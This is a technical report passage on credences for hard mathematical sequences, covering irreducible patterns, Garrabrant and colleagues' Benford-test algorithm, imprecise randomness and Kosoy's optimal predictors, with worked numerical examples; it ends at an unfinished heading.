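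Another reply, which Bienvenu and Shen also mention, is that von Mises's axioms were meant to capture only the part of randomness that probability requires. This reply seems sufficient for setting credences, because the gambler's profit can be extremely small. *Elementary Proof of a Theorem of Jean Ville*, by Lieb, Osherson and Weinstein, constructs sequences in which the number of 1s among the first n terms falls short of n/2 by at most a constant times n^ε, where ε can be any positive number. With ε = 1/10 and a constant of 1, someone who has bet $1 on 0 ten billion times is at most $20 ahead. A reasoner with credence 1/2 who took the other side has lost at most two billionths of a dollar per bet. In ten billion fair tosses, a lead of 100,000 for either side would be unremarkable. Ville's objection matters more if the standard is total winnings, since the gambler's lead eventually grows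 to $1,000 and then to $1 million.

### The Benford test

Wald built his sequences to defeat a list of rules. When a sequence comes from ordinary mathematics, people usually have to guess whether its frequency is stable. The Benford test of Garrabrant and colleagues rests on such a guess about the numbers 3↑ⁿ3, which are all powers of 3. To pass the test, a program's credence that the first digit of 3↑ⁿ3 is a 1 must tend to log₁₀ 2, or about 0.30103, as the number of arrows n grows.

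The target comes from Benford's law, according to which the first digit of many naturally occurring numbers is d with frequency log₁₀(1 + 1/d). For powers of 3, this is a theorem. A number starts with a 1 exactly when the fractional part of its base-ten logarithm is below log₁₀ 2, which is about 0.301. The logarithm of 3^k is k × 0.47712…, so the logarithm of 3^9 = 19,683 is about 4.294, with fractional part 0.294. Because no power of 3 is also a power of 10, 0.47712… is irrational. The fractional parts of the multiples of an irrational number spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the fraction of them below log₁₀ 2 is itself log₁₀ 2. Among the first twenty powers of 3, six start with a 1.

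The theorem covers all the powers of 3 taken together. It does not cover the sequence 3↑ⁿ3, an extremely sparse selection from them that begins with 3^3, then 3^27, then a number too large to write out. Garrabrant and colleagues conjecture that the first digits of this sequence also follow Benford's law.

The last digit shows how badly such a step can go wrong. The last digits of the powers of 3 repeat in the cycle 3, 9, 7, 1, so a quarter of all powers of 3 end in a 7. But every number 3↑ⁿ3 ends in a 7, because its exponent is an odd power of 3. Odd powers of 3 leave remainder 3 when divided by 4, so the last digit is always the third in the cycle. A reasoner who used the frequency among all powers of 3 would give a credence of 1/4 to something that is always true. Nobody knows a similar shortcut for the first digit, and the conjecture is that there isn't one.

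### Irreducible patterns

Precisely stated, this conjecture is that the statements form an "irreducible pattern". The definition uses Garrabrant and colleagues' numbered list of statements and a time limit T(N) that grows with N. Let S be an infinite set of these numbers, such as those of all the statements about the first digit of 3↑ⁿ3. The definition first requires that every statement whose number is in S be provable or disprovable, and that some machine be able to tell within time T(N) whether N is in S.

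Now let W be any machine that can serve as a selection rule, and let k(W) be the length of its program in bits. The rule picks out those N in S that W accepts within time T(N). If it picks out at least m of them, let r(m, W) be the share of true statements among the first m. Then S is an irreducible pattern with probability p if there is a constant c such that, for every W and every m from 3 upwards,

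|r(m, W) − p| < c · k(W) · √(log log m) / √m.

The √m is in the denominator because chance typically makes the share of heads in m tosses differ from the true probability by an amount proportional to 1/√m. With 100 times as many tosses, the typical error is one tenth as large.

The factor √(log log m), with natural logarithms, is there because the bound has to hold at every m, not just at one chosen in advance. Someone who keeps tossing a fair coin forever will see unusually large deviations from time to time. By a theorem called the law of the iterated logarithm, these keep exceeding any fixed multiple of 1/√m, but with this extra factor some multiple is large enough to contain all of them. The factor grows very slowly, from 1.49 at m = 10^4 to 1.71 at m = 10^8. (The count starts at 3 because log log 2 is negative and has no real square root.)

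The factor k(W) allows larger deviations for longer rules. There are about 2^k programs of k bits, and if enough rules select from the same coin flips, some will pick a subsequence with an unusual frequency by chance. A long program can even contain a list of a thousand positions where the statements are true. Its frequency is then 1 for the first 1,000 picks, but the list takes at least about a thousand bits, so the bound at m = 1,000 is at least about 44c, and the frequency satisfies it unless c is tiny.

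The constant c is the same for all rules and all m, but it can be as large as necessary. With c = 1, the bound is as follows.

| Length of the rule | m = 10^4 | m = 10^8 |
|---|---|---|
| each bit contributes | 0.0149 | 0.000171 |
| 20 bits | 0.298 | 0.0034 |
| 1,000 bits | 14.9 | 0.171 |

For a 20-bit rule and p = 0.30103, anywhere from 0.3% to 60% of the first 10,000 picks could be true. After a hundred million picks, the share must be between 29.8% and 30.4%. For a 1,000-bit rule, the bound after 10,000 picks is 14.9, which rules nothing out because two shares can't differ by more than 1. It takes about 3.2 × 10^10 picks for that bound to drop to 0.01.

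The alternating sequence fails for every p. Picking the even positions gives a share of 1 at every m, and picking the odd positions gives 0, so at least one share is always at least 0.5 from p. The bound falls below 0.5 after about 410,000 picks, even if c is 10 and each rule takes 20 bits.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that coin flips pass. If each statement in S were true with probability p, independently of the others, S would be an irreducible pattern with probability 1. In outline:

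1. Take a single rule. It chose its flips without looking at them, so the chosen flips are just another run of coin flips. By the law of the iterated logarithm, their deviations stay below some multiple of √(log log m)/√m.
2. Choose a multiple so large that the chance of ever exceeding it is at most a small number ε. The chance of exceeding roughly double that multiple is at most ε², because after the first excess the later flips would have to produce another one as large. Each further doubling squares the chance again.
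3. Group the rules by length, with each group going up to twice the length of the one before. The number of rules grows fast from group to group, but the allowance k(W) grows too, and the chance of a violation falls faster than the number of rules rises. With ε = 1/400, the chance that any rule violates the bound is at most 0.01 for the first group, 0.0001 for the next and 0.00000001 for the one after.

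The total is just over 1%, so there is an almost 99% chance that the chosen c works for all rules at once. A smaller ε requires a larger c but brings this chance arbitrarily close to 1.

This proof makes the definition reasonable, but it does not show that the first digits of 3↑ⁿ3 satisfy it. Also, the rules get time T(N), while the program that states the credences gets about N⁴ log T(N) times as much, because Garrabrant and colleagues' method for passing the test needs it. With that extra time, a program might find a pattern that all the rules miss, and p would then not be the best credence it could give.

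### What a limit leaves out

A limiting frequency implies nothing about any finite stretch. Replacing the first trillion terms of a sequence with 1s leaves its limiting frequency unchanged. The definition of an irreducible pattern has the same weakness despite its explicit bound, because the bound includes an unspecified constant c. Suppose that the first million statements are all true and the later ones behave like flips of a coin with p = 0.30103. For the 20-bit rule "pick everything", the gap between the observed frequency and p is 0.699 at m = 1,000,000, and c = 22 is enough to allow it. A larger c allows the gaps for the other rules. So no amount of data can refute the claim that a set is an irreducible pattern as long as c is unknown.

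Andrei Kolmogorov made the same complaint about von Mises's theory. Bienvenu and Shen quote him as writing in 1963 that limiting frequency does nothing to justify applying probability to real problems, where the number of trials is always finite. He suggested a finite replacement. In a large population, a property can have almost the same frequency in every large subpopulation selected by a sufficiently simple rule, and there are few simple rules.

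There are about 2.1 million programs of up to 20 bits. Suppose each picks 10,000 terms from a sequence of coin flips that land heads with probability p. By a standard inequality, the chance that any program's share of heads differs from p by more than 0.04 is less than one in ten million. So if one program's share differs from p by 0.1, the reasoner has good evidence of a real pattern in the sequence.

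Passing the check still doesn't guarantee anything about later terms. In von Mises's example, the logarithms of consecutive integers near 1,000 differ by about 43 units in the fifth decimal place, and the digits in that place look disorderly. Near 10,000 the difference is only about 4 units, so a 0 is followed by a 4 or a 5. Near 1,000,000 each digit repeats about 23 times in a row. A tenth of the digits there are still 0s, but about 96% of the digits right after a 0 are also 0s.

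Some sequences have no limiting frequency. One example is the sequence of statements "the number n starts with a 1" for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The share of numbers that start with a 1 is exactly 1/9 up to 999, about 5/9 up to 1,999, and 1/9 again up to 9,999. It keeps rising and falling between these values as n grows.

de Cooman and De Bock (2021), in *Randomness is inherently imprecise*, allow the probability to be an interval, which they interpret as a pair of prices. A forecaster who announces the interval from 0.3 to 0.7 will pay up to 30 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the next term is a 1, and will sell the same bet for 70 cents or more. An opponent can accept any of these offers at any stage, in any amount, but can't borrow. The sequence is random for the interval if no computable strategy makes the opponent unlimited money.

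If a sequence is random for an interval, its frequency eventually stays inside that interval or arbitrarily close to it. The same is true of every infinite subsequence selected by a computable rule. Persiau, De Bock and de Cooman (2020) prove this for sequences with any finite number of possible values in *Computable randomness is about more than probabilities*. They also prove that every sequence is random for at least one interval. The interval from 0 to 1 always works, because a forecaster who offers nothing for a bet that pays at most a dollar, and sells it only for a dollar, can't lose.

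Their central example also shows that an interval can be necessary even when the overall frequency exists. Suppose the odd terms behave like independent coin flips that give 1 with probability 0.3, and the even terms like flips that give 1 with probability 0.7. Overall, half the terms are 1s, but the sequence is not random for 1/2. The narrowest interval that works is from 0.3 to 0.7, because picking the odd or even terms gives those frequencies. For 0, 1, 0, 1, … the narrowest interval is from 0 to 1.

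In both cases, a reasoner who can tell odd positions from even ones should use two credences, and needs an interval only if they ignore the position. But De Cooman and De Bock prove that some sequences are random for a fixed interval and not for any more precise computable forecasts, including forecasts that change from term to term.

These results must be changed to help with hard sequences, because "computable" again includes computations that take too long. An opponent who can compute the terms bets only when certain of winning, so a computable sequence with infinitely many 0s and infinitely many 1s is random only for the whole interval from 0 to 1. If only quick strategies are allowed, such a sequence can be random for a narrower interval, such as 0.3 to 0.7. A bounded reasoner could then buy bets at prices below 0.3, sell them above 0.7 and refuse to trade in between. But if it has to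 state a single credence, the interval doesn't determine which number to choose.

### From a known frequency to a credence

Even a stable frequency doesn't justify a matching credence without a further argument. Barrett and Chen (2025), in *Algorithmic Randomness, Exchangeability, and the Principal Principle*, offer one for physical chance. The Principal Principle is the philosopher David Lewis's rule that someone who knows that an event has chance x, and has no inside information about the outcome, should have credence x in it. The rule doesn't follow from the laws of probability, and arguments for it tend to assume it.

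Barrett and Chen's derivation uses two assumptions. The first is exchangeability, which means that a person's credence in a series of tosses depends only on how many heads it contains, not on their order. Bruno de Finetti proved that such a person's credences are a weighted mixture of coins with different biases, and that the person is certain some limiting frequency exists. The second assumption is a law of nature stating that the infinite sequence of tosses is Martin-Löf random with frequency 1/2. This law rules out every other limiting frequency. An ordinary probabilistic law only gives the others probability 0, and ignoring them for that reason would already use the rule that Barrett and Chen want to prove. A person who fully accepts Barrett and Chen's law has to give all the weight in the mixture to the fair coin, so their credence in heads on each toss is exactly 1/2, whatever the other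 tosses show.

They also prove a version for finite sequences. If the history has 2^100 tosses and the series contains 2^10 of them, the credence in any particular outcome of the series differs from the fair-coin value by about 10^-11.

This can't be applied directly to the digits of pi. Martin-Löf random sequences keep their frequency under every computable selection rule, but no computable sequence with a frequency strictly between 0 and 1 does. The required law is therefore false for every such sequence, however hard it is to compute, and a reasoner who knows that a program computes pi can see this. The finite version also fails. It requires that a history of 2^100 bits have no description shorter than about 2^100 − 2^50 bits, but a program of a few thousand bits prints the first 2^100 binary digits of pi. The proof also assumes that someone who believes a law believes all its logical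 consequences. This is logical omniscience again, but the proof uses only one consequence, the limiting frequency, which is easy to see.

A much simpler argument still works for a reasoner with limited time. Suppose it considers 1,000 far digits of pi, expects 100 of them to be 7s, and gives each the same credence x of being a 7. The expected number of 7s is the sum of the credences, so 1,000x = 100 and x = 0.1. This argument uses only addition, without infinite sequences or a law of nature. The equal credences are reasonable as long as no quick rule picks out digits among which 7s are more or less common. The reasoner must justify the expected count of 100 separately, using digits that people have computed, because nobody has computed the far ones.

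## How can a reasoner find the right frequency for itself?

Expecting 100 of 1,000 far digits of pi to be 7s is reasonable only if the computed digits are the right cases to count. They obviously are for pi, but most statements belong to many classes with different frequencies. "The first digit of 3↑⁵3 is a 1" is a statement about a power of 3, and about 30% of powers of 3 start with a 1. It also belongs to the class of itself and every true statement of arithmetic, where practically everything is true, and to the class of itself and every false one. A reasoner with enough freedom in choosing the reference class (the set of similar questions whose frequency sets the credence) could justify any credence.

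The 2015 paper by Garrabrant and colleagues on the Benford test gives an algorithm that chooses the reference class itself. An irreducible pattern is a set of statements whose truth frequency stays close to some p under every quick selection rule. The algorithm's credences approach p on every such pattern, without being given p or a list of the statements in the pattern.

### Objections and answers

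To assign a credence to statement number N, the algorithm tests each of the values 0, 1/N, 2/N, …, 1 as a candidate probability P, using short programs in two roles.

- A program Y serves as an objection. It selects some statements, including statement N, and the objection is that the share of true ones among them is not P.
- A program X serves as an answer. It picks out a reference class, which must also include statement N, and the answer is that P fits the statements that are in this class and that Y selects.

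Every program shorter than log N bits plays both roles, as long as it accepts N within T(N) steps. For N = 1,000,000, these are programs of up to 19 bits. For each pair of programs, the algorithm then does the following:

1. It goes through statements 1 to N in order and picks those that both X and Y accept, giving each program T(i) steps for statement i.
2. For each statement it picks, it runs a checker for up to T(N) steps. The checker looks for a proof or disproof from ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory.
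3. It stops counting at the first picked statement that the checker can't settle in that time.
4. It records Q, the number of statements counted, and F, the share of them that are true.

The checker needs a cutoff. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, a series of posts about this approach, explains that without one, the checker runs forever on a statement that has neither a proof nor a disproof.

With K(X) and K(Y) for the lengths of the two programs in bits, the score of a candidate P against this pair is

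B(X, Y, P) = max( K(X), |F − P| · √Q / (K(Y) · √(log log Q)) ).

The algorithm outputs the P that minimises

max over Y of ( min over X of B(X, Y, P) ).

In words, it finds the best answer to each objection to P and gives P the score of the objection whose best answer is worst. It then chooses the P with the lowest score.

The second quantity in B is the gap between F and P divided by the bound from the definition of an irreducible pattern, with Y as the selection rule and c = 1.

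The other quantity, K(X), is a penalty for complicated reference classes. Without it, an answer could list statement N together with a thousand unrelated true statements, and P = 1 would look perfect. The penalty gives such an answer a score of about 1,000 or more for the length of the list alone. In the 2016 conference version, Garrabrant and colleagues describe the aim as finding a reference class that is simple and passes tests for pseudorandomness, since another class is then unlikely to do better.

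### A case with two reference classes

Suppose N is 100,000,002 and the algorithm has only two programs, a 10-bit one that accepts every number and a 12-bit one that accepts only even numbers. A real run would use every program of up to 26 bits that accepts N. The checker can settle the first 100 million statements but not the next two. Among the settled statements, 80% of the even-numbered ones and 20% of the odd-numbered ones are true, so 50% are true overall. Statement N is even-numbered, so a sensible credence for it is 0.8.

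The table gives the scores for two candidates.

| Objection Y | Answer X | Score of P = 0.5 | Score of P = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| everything | everything | 10 | 176 |
| everything | even numbers | 125 | 12 |
| even numbers | everything | 104 | 10 |
| even numbers | even numbers | 104 | 12 |

For P = 0.5, exactly half of the settled statements are true, so the first objection has a good answer, but the second objection has none. Whichever reference class X picks out, the statements it shares with Y are the even-numbered ones, which leave a gap of 0.3 over 50 million cases. The best answer scores 104, so 0.5 scores 104.

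For P = 0.8, the objection is that only half of all statements are true. The answer is to consider only the even-numbered statements, which takes 12 bits. The other objection takes 10 bits. 0.8 therefore scores 12, which is much better than the score for 0.5.

Any P within about 0.029 of 0.8 also scores 12, because its gap is too small to outweigh the penalty for the program. The algorithm keeps the first of the tied candidates, so it prints about 0.771. With a hundred times as many statements, it would print about 0.797. With only 10,000 settled statements, no gap is large enough to affect the score, so every candidate scores 10 and the algorithm prints 0.

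Choosing the lowest tied value also breaks coherence, because the same method would give about 0.171 on a matching list of the negations, and 0.771 and 0.171 don't add up to 1.

### Why the output approaches p

Let S be an irreducible pattern with probability p, and let Z be the program that recognises its members. The proof has two lemmas, the first using Z as an answer and the second using it as an objection.

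**The right candidate always has a low score.** This candidate is the multiple of 1/N just below p, with Z as the answer to every objection. The statements that Z and an objection Y both accept are the members of S that Y selects. Because S is an irreducible pattern, the share of true statements among the first Q of these stays within the bound around p. The second quantity in the score would therefore be less than the pattern's constant c if P were exactly p. Rounding p adds a little, but K(Z) is enough to cover it, so the score stays below C = K(Z) + c however large N is.

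**A wrong candidate eventually has a high score.** Suppose P is at least ε away from p, and use Z as the objection. An answer X of C bits or more already scores at least C. That leaves finitely many shorter programs. Some of them have only finitely many statements in common with S, and they drop out once N is past the last of these, because X has to accept N. Each of the others shares infinitely many statements with S. The checker can settle every one of them given enough time, so Q grows without limit as N grows. The share F stays close to p and therefore far from P, and the score is at least

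ε · √Q / (K(Z) · √(log log Q)) − c.

This eventually exceeds C for every one of the remaining programs, so the objection has no answer that scores below C.

So for large enough N, some candidate scores below C, and every candidate further than ε from p scores at least C. The output is the candidate with the lowest score, so it lies within ε of p. Since ε can be as small as we like, the output converges to p.

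The proof also shows roughly how slow this is. Suppose Z has 20 bits and c = 1, so C = 21. To rule out candidates 0.01 away from p, the last expression has to reach 21, which takes about six billion settled statements. Every program of up to 20 bits that is still under consideration must share that many settled statements with S.

### The running time

The algorithm has four nested loops. It goes through N + 1 candidates, fewer than N objections, fewer than N answers and up to N statements, so it reaches the innermost steps about N⁴ times. Each of those steps simulates another program for up to T(N) steps, and a universal machine (one that can run any program) needs about T(N) log T(N) steps for this. The total is

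O(T(N) · N⁴ · log T(N)).

With N = 1,000,000 and a modest limit of T(N) = N, each check can take up to a million steps. Ignoring constant factors, the total is about 2 × 10^31 steps. The machine from the start of this report, which does 10^18 steps a second, would need more than 600,000 years.

Garrabrant and colleagues wanted only to show that the running time is not far above T(N), so they did not try to make the code efficient. For example, F and Q don't depend on P, so the algorithm could count once for each pair of programs instead of repeating the count for every candidate, which would remove a factor of N. With T(N) = 2^N and N = 1,000, T(N) is about 10^301 and the whole algorithm takes about 10^316 steps, which is close on the scale of such limits. They say in the 2016 version that the running time is not practically useful, but the result shows that a single program can learn the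 frequencies of all irreducible patterns.

Optimal predictor schemes, another family of methods, can do something similar. *Optimal predictor schemes pass a Benford test* defines a counterpart of irreducible patterns for randomly drawn questions, and proves that these schemes give a nearly constant answer on them.

### Bias among settled cases

The algorithm stops at the first unsettled statement because skipping it and counting the rest can give the wrong frequency if true and false statements are settled at different rates. Suppose 50 of 100 statements are true, and the checker has settled 45 of the true ones but only 15 of the false ones. Counting only the settled statements would give a frequency of 45/60, or 75%, instead of the correct 50%.

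Biases like this are common, because the length of a proof often depends on the answer. Suppose the statements have the form "n is composite", for whole numbers near a million, and the checker has time only to divide n by the primes below 100. It settles about 88% of the statements, and all of those are true, because it can settle a statement only by finding a divisor, which proves that n is composite. The naive frequency is therefore 100%, even though about one in 14 of these numbers is prime.

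If the bias persists, more cases only make the algorithm more confident of the wrong value. Suppose the checker settles 60 million statements out of 100 million in the same proportions as before. A naive count gives F = 0.75 and Q = 60,000,000. Against a 10-bit objection, the correct candidate 0.5 would score 114, while 0.75 would be penalized only for the reference class.

The stopping rule prevents the algorithm from skipping a hard statement and counting an easier one later. In the example with 100 statements, if the 40 unsettled ones are scattered at random, the count stops after one or two statements on average. As N grows, the checker has more time and the count moves forward. Once the checker has settled all 100, the count includes 50 true statements and 50 false ones, so F is 50%.

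A short count can still be biased. If the checker has settled the first statement, that statement is three times as likely to be true as false. But Q is then tiny, so a wrong F has almost no effect on the score. A long count can't be far off on an irreducible pattern, because it covers *all* of the first Q selected statements, easy and hard, and the definition limits how far their share of true ones can be from p. The first lemma depends on this. The definition sets no such limit for a subset containing only the statements the checker settled.

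*Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016) handles missing answers differently. Its method compares forecasters only along chains of questions in which each answer arrives before the next prediction. Its guarantee is similarly restricted to cases where the answers eventually arrive.

### What one undecidable statement does

The checker can never settle some statements. If ZFC is consistent, it contains neither a proof nor a disproof of the continuum hypothesis, which says that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers. If the 1,000th statement in a reference class is undecidable in this way, any count that includes it stops permanently at 999.

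With a count of 999, the second part of the score against a 10-bit objection is only about 2.3, even if F and P differ by 1, the largest gap possible. That is less than the length in bits of almost any program, so this class can no longer rule out any candidate, however many of its later statements the checker settles.

The same thing can happen with a statement that is decidable but takes very long to decide. A person who wants to know whether 3↑⁵3 starts with a 1 will think of the powers of 3 and give a probability of 0.30103. But the class of all powers of 3, in any notation, also includes 3↑³3, and probably nobody will ever know its first digit. The statement that 3↑³3 starts with a 1 is short, so it comes early in a natural numbering, and the count stops when it reaches that statement.

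A program needs only a few extra bits to make an exception for the undecidable statement. If the remaining statements form an irreducible pattern, the convergence proof applies to them. This works for any finite number of exceptions, and also for infinitely many if a quick rule can identify them.

It fails when undecidable statements keep turning up unpredictably. If each statement has a 1/3 chance of being undecidable, the chance that a given count gets through its first 30 statements without reaching an undecidable one is about 1 in 190,000. A longer program can skip a few more undecidable statements, but it gains too few statements to make up for the extra bits.

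### The Benford test with gaps

The "Benford test with gaps", a proposed standard for sequences of this kind, replaces the usual biased coin with a three-sided one. A set of statements is a (p, q)-irreducible pattern if a program can quickly recognise its members and no quick rule can distinguish the statements from independent tosses that come out provable with probability p, disprovable with probability q, and undecidable with probability 1 − p − q. The proposal leaves the exact definition open, but a truly random sequence of this kind should satisfy it with probability 1.

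A method M passes the test if the distance between its credences and the interval from p to 1 − q shrinks to zero. If provable, disprovable and undecidable statements each make up a third of the sequence, the interval runs from 1/3 to 2/3. The frequency of true statements is 1/3 if all the undecidable ones count as false, and 2/3 if they all count as true.

No method M can, in general, meet the stronger requirement of approaching p/(p + q), the share of true statements among the decidable ones, which is exactly 1/2 in the example. The proof uses M's own credences to construct a case where M fails. The stronger requirement ignores undecidable statements because a bet on one never pays out either way.

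We can construct a sequence in which each statement is true, false or "open", each with probability 1/3. When the nth statement is open, it is provable if M gives a credence below 3/5 at least n times over the whole sequence, and undecidable otherwise.

- *M goes below 3/5 only finitely often, say 40 times.* Then the open statements among the first 40 are true, and all the later ones are undecidable. A finite number of changes doesn't affect the pattern, so a third of the statements are still true, a third false and a third undecidable, and M has to approach 1/2. But 1/2 is below 3/5, so M must go below 3/5 infinitely often, which is a contradiction.
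- *M goes below 3/5 infinitely often.* Then every open statement is true, and none is undecidable. Two thirds of the statements are true and one third are false, so M has to approach 2/3. But a method that keeps returning to values below 3/5 can't approach 2/3.

Any other threshold between 1/2 and 2/3 would work equally well. (The original argument attaches the condition to every statement with an "or", which in the second case makes the false statements true as well. M then has to approach 1, and it fails for the same reason.)

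M can still pass the weaker test under this construction. If M's credences approach 2/3, they fall below 3/5 only finitely often. A third of the statements then remain undecidable, so 2/3 is the upper end of the permitted interval.

The proposal did not include an algorithm that passes the test with gaps. At the time, every known way of passing the ordinary Benford test relied on stopping at the first unsettled statement, which also seemed to interfere with coherence.

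### Statements with neither a proof nor a disproof

Earlier work had mainly been about undecidable statements. In *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of the algorithm, Garrabrant says a common approach is to "change the question, assume logical omniscience" and give probabilities only to statements that the axioms leave open. The 2015 algorithm's guarantee instead covers only statements that the axioms settle.

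To see how the algorithm treats a single statement ψ, Garrabrant and colleagues consider the list ψ, not-not-ψ, not-not-not-not-ψ and so on. The entries are equivalent, but each has its own number N, so the algorithm gets more time for each successive entry. If ψ is provable, the whole list is true and forms an irreducible pattern with probability 1, so the credences approach 1. If ψ is disprovable, they approach 0. If ψ is neither, the checker never settles any entry, and it is unclear whether the credences converge.

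The paper ends with two open questions. Can a method learn the frequency of every irreducible pattern and also settle on a limiting credence for every statement? If so, can those limiting credences be coherent?

The two goals are not obviously incompatible. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* points out that the first depends only on credences in decidable statements, while the further requirement depends only on credences in undecidable ones. But a reasoner can't simply use one method for the decidable statements and another for the rest, because no program can determine in general which statements are undecidable. If a search has found no proof or disproof of a statement, however long it has run, the statement may be undecidable or may have a proof that the search hasn't reached yet.

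A year later, Garrabrant and colleagues proved in *Logical Induction* that their new method's credences converge for every statement and that the limits are coherent. But their theorem about learning pseudorandom frequencies still covers only decidable statements.

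## What if a second sequence carries information about the first?

Suppose a hard sequence comes with a helper sequence of 0s and 1s that carries information about it. Half the terms of the hard sequence are true, and the helper is 1 half the time. Where the helper is 1, 90% of the terms are true, and where it is 0, 10% are. How a reasoner should use this information depends on whether it can compute the helper in time.

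### A helper that is cheap to compute

A reasoner that can compute the helper can treat it as a selection rule. As with any quick rule, it should then use the conditional frequency, which is the frequency among the terms with the same helper value. The overall frequency is still correct, since half of 0.9 plus half of 0.1 is 0.5, but it is a worse guide. Under the squared penalty, the average losses are:

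- 0.25 for a credence of 0.5 in every term;
- 0.09 for a credence of 0.9 where the helper is 1 and 0.1 where it is 0;
- 0.1 for a credence of 1 where the helper is 1 and 0 where it is 0, because the helper misleads on one term in ten.

The conditional frequency has the lowest average loss of any way of using the helper's value. A reasoner that stays at 0.5 is also easy to exploit, as it was with the alternating sequence, because a seller can choose to offer it bets only where the helper is 0.

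Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, describes a case where a cheap helper changes a decision. A car passes with the number plate 7614829, and a friend who is only guessing offers odds of 10 to 1 that the number is composite. Taking the other side pays if the chance that the number is prime is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. Only about 6% of all numbers of this size are prime, so on a $1 stake the expected loss is 34 cents. But a little mental arithmetic shows that 2, 3 and 5 don't divide the number, and about 22% of such numbers are prime. The expected result is now a profit of $1.42. (The number is 271 × 28,099, so the friend wins.)

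### A helper that is as hard as the sequence itself

Suppose X and Y are two hard sequences that are always equal, and each looks to a reasoner with limited time like flips of a coin that comes up true one time in three. For instance, two programs might compute the base-three digits of pi from different formulas, with X recording where the first program's digit is 0 and Y recording where the second's is. Knowing a term of Y would give the reasoner the matching term of X, but it can't compute Y either, so it should assign a credence of 1/3 to each term of both sequences.

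The trouble starts with questions about both sequences at once. A reasoner that treats X and Y as independent multiplies its credences and gets 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 for "both are true". The correct value is 1/3. For "exactly one is true" it gets 4/9, and the correct value is 0. If X and Y were never true together, its answers would be wrong in the other direction:

| | Both true | Exactly one true | Neither true |
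|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y always equal | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| X and Y independent | 1/9 | 4/9 | 4/9 |
| X and Y never both true | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Each sequence has frequency 1/3 in all three rows, so the frequencies of single sequences limit the credences in combinations but don't determine them. If two sequences have frequencies p and q, the share of terms where both are true can be anything from p + q − 1 (or 0, if that is negative) to the smaller of p and q. For two frequencies of 1/3, the range is 0 to 1/3. For two frequencies of 0.9, it is 0.8 to 0.9, so a reasoner that assumes independence and says 0.81 is off by at most 0.09.

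A reasoner that assumes X and Y are independent can lose a lot of money when they are equal. If it buys a $1 bet on "exactly one is true" for each of 900 terms, at its own price of 4/9 of a dollar, it pays $400 and wins nothing. If it also sells a $1 bet on "both are true" for each term, at 1/9 of a dollar, it takes in $100 and pays out about $300.

The reasoner can discover the connection without computing any far terms, if it can compute some early ones. If X and Y were independent, they would agree on 5/9 of their terms, and the chance that they agreed on all of the first twenty would be about 1 in 130,000. Agreement on all twenty therefore supports a credence near 1/3 in "both are true", as long as the far terms resemble the early ones.

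A variation on one of Kosoy's examples shows that looking at pairs isn't always enough. Take a one-way function g, which is easy to compute and hard to undo, and suppose it never gives two different bit strings the same output. Someone picks a secret string x and publishes g(x) and another string y. The question is whether the number of positions where x and y both have a 1 is odd. For x = 1011 and y = 0110 there is one such position, so the answer is yes. The published strings determine the answer, because only one string has the output g(x). Still, Kosoy proves that a constant credence of 1/2 does as well as any efficient method, up to a negligible difference.

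We can ask the same question about one secret x and three published strings: y, z, and the string w that has a 1 exactly where y and z differ. An efficient reasoner should give each answer a credence of 1/2 of being yes, and any two answers look to it like independent coin flips. But the answer for w is yes exactly when the answers for y and z differ, so three yeses are impossible, although they would have probability 1/8 if all three answers were independent.

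### Errors that nothing computable can predict

With the easy-to-compute helper, the credence of 0.5 failed because the reasoner could have predicted its errors. The credence was too low where the helper was 1 and too high where it was 0. To fix this in general, we can require the reasoner's error to be uncorrelated with every quantity the reasoner could compute in time.

This requirement follows from minimising the squared loss. Let f be 1 if a statement is true and 0 if it is false, let P be the reasoner's credence, and let S be any quantity it can compute in time. E stands for the average over the questions. If the reasoner replaces P with P − tS for some number t, its average loss changes by

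t² · E[S²] − 2t · E[(P − f) · S].

If E[(P − f) · S] = d ≠ 0, choosing t = d/E[S²] lowers the loss by d²/E[S²]. A reasoner whose error correlates with S can therefore do better.

In the opening example, P is 0.5. Let S be the helper, which is 1 half the time. When the helper is 1, P − f averages 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4, so d = −0.2. Since E[S²] is 0.5, t = −0.4, and the new credence is 0.9 when the helper is 1 and still 0.5 when it is 0. The loss falls by 0.04/0.5 = 0.08, from 0.25 to 0.17. Repeating the step with S equal to 1 when the helper is 0, and 0 otherwise, lowers the credence on those terms to 0.1 and the loss to 0.09. No function of the helper's value now correlates with the error.

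Kosoy proves that the two standards are nearly equivalent. If P's error is uncorrelated with every efficient quantity, no efficient method has a noticeably lower loss than P. The converse is less precise. If no efficient method beats P by more than 0.0001, the correlation between P's error and an efficient quantity between −1 and 1 can still be as large as about 0.01, the square root of that margin.

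Her counterpart of an irreducible pattern uses the same idea. For each size k, she draws questions at random from a distribution over questions of that size. She calls f irreducible with expectation α if

E[(f − α) · A] is negligible

for every efficient rule A whose value is always 0 or 1. "Efficient" means that the running time is at most some polynomial in k, and "negligible" means within a chosen error allowance that shrinks as k grows. A works as a selection rule that picks the questions where A = 1. The average is the share of questions it picks, multiplied by the gap between their frequency and α. For α = 0.5 and the rule "pick where the helper is 1", this is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 at every size, so the condition fails. A rule that picks one question in a million can't change the average by more than a millionth, whatever frequency it finds.

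An optimal predictor is an efficient method whose average squared loss no other efficient method beats by more than a negligible amount. Kosoy's result is that on an irreducible f, the credences of every optimal predictor approach α. The argument is short:

1. Let P be an optimal predictor. Its error f − P is nearly uncorrelated with every efficient quantity, by the argument about t above.
2. Since f is irreducible, f − α is nearly uncorrelated with every efficient 0-or-1 rule. The same holds for other bounded efficient quantities, because averaging rules of the form "is the quantity above t?" over many values of t reproduces the quantity.
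3. P − α is itself an efficient quantity. So E[(f − α)(P − α)] and E[(f − P)(P − α)] are both close to 0. Subtracting the second from the first leaves E[(P − α)²], which must also be close to 0.

The random draw of questions is essential. An optimal predictor has to do nearly as well at every size as each of the two trivial methods, "always say 0" and "always say 1". The Benford test has only one question for each number of arrows, so at each size one of these methods is exactly right. Kosoy shows that in such cases only a method that computes the answers almost perfectly can be optimal. The problem disappears if each size is a large block of terms and the question is a random term from the block, because a constant credence of 0.301 then has a lower average loss than either trivial method.

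#### Finding the useful helpers

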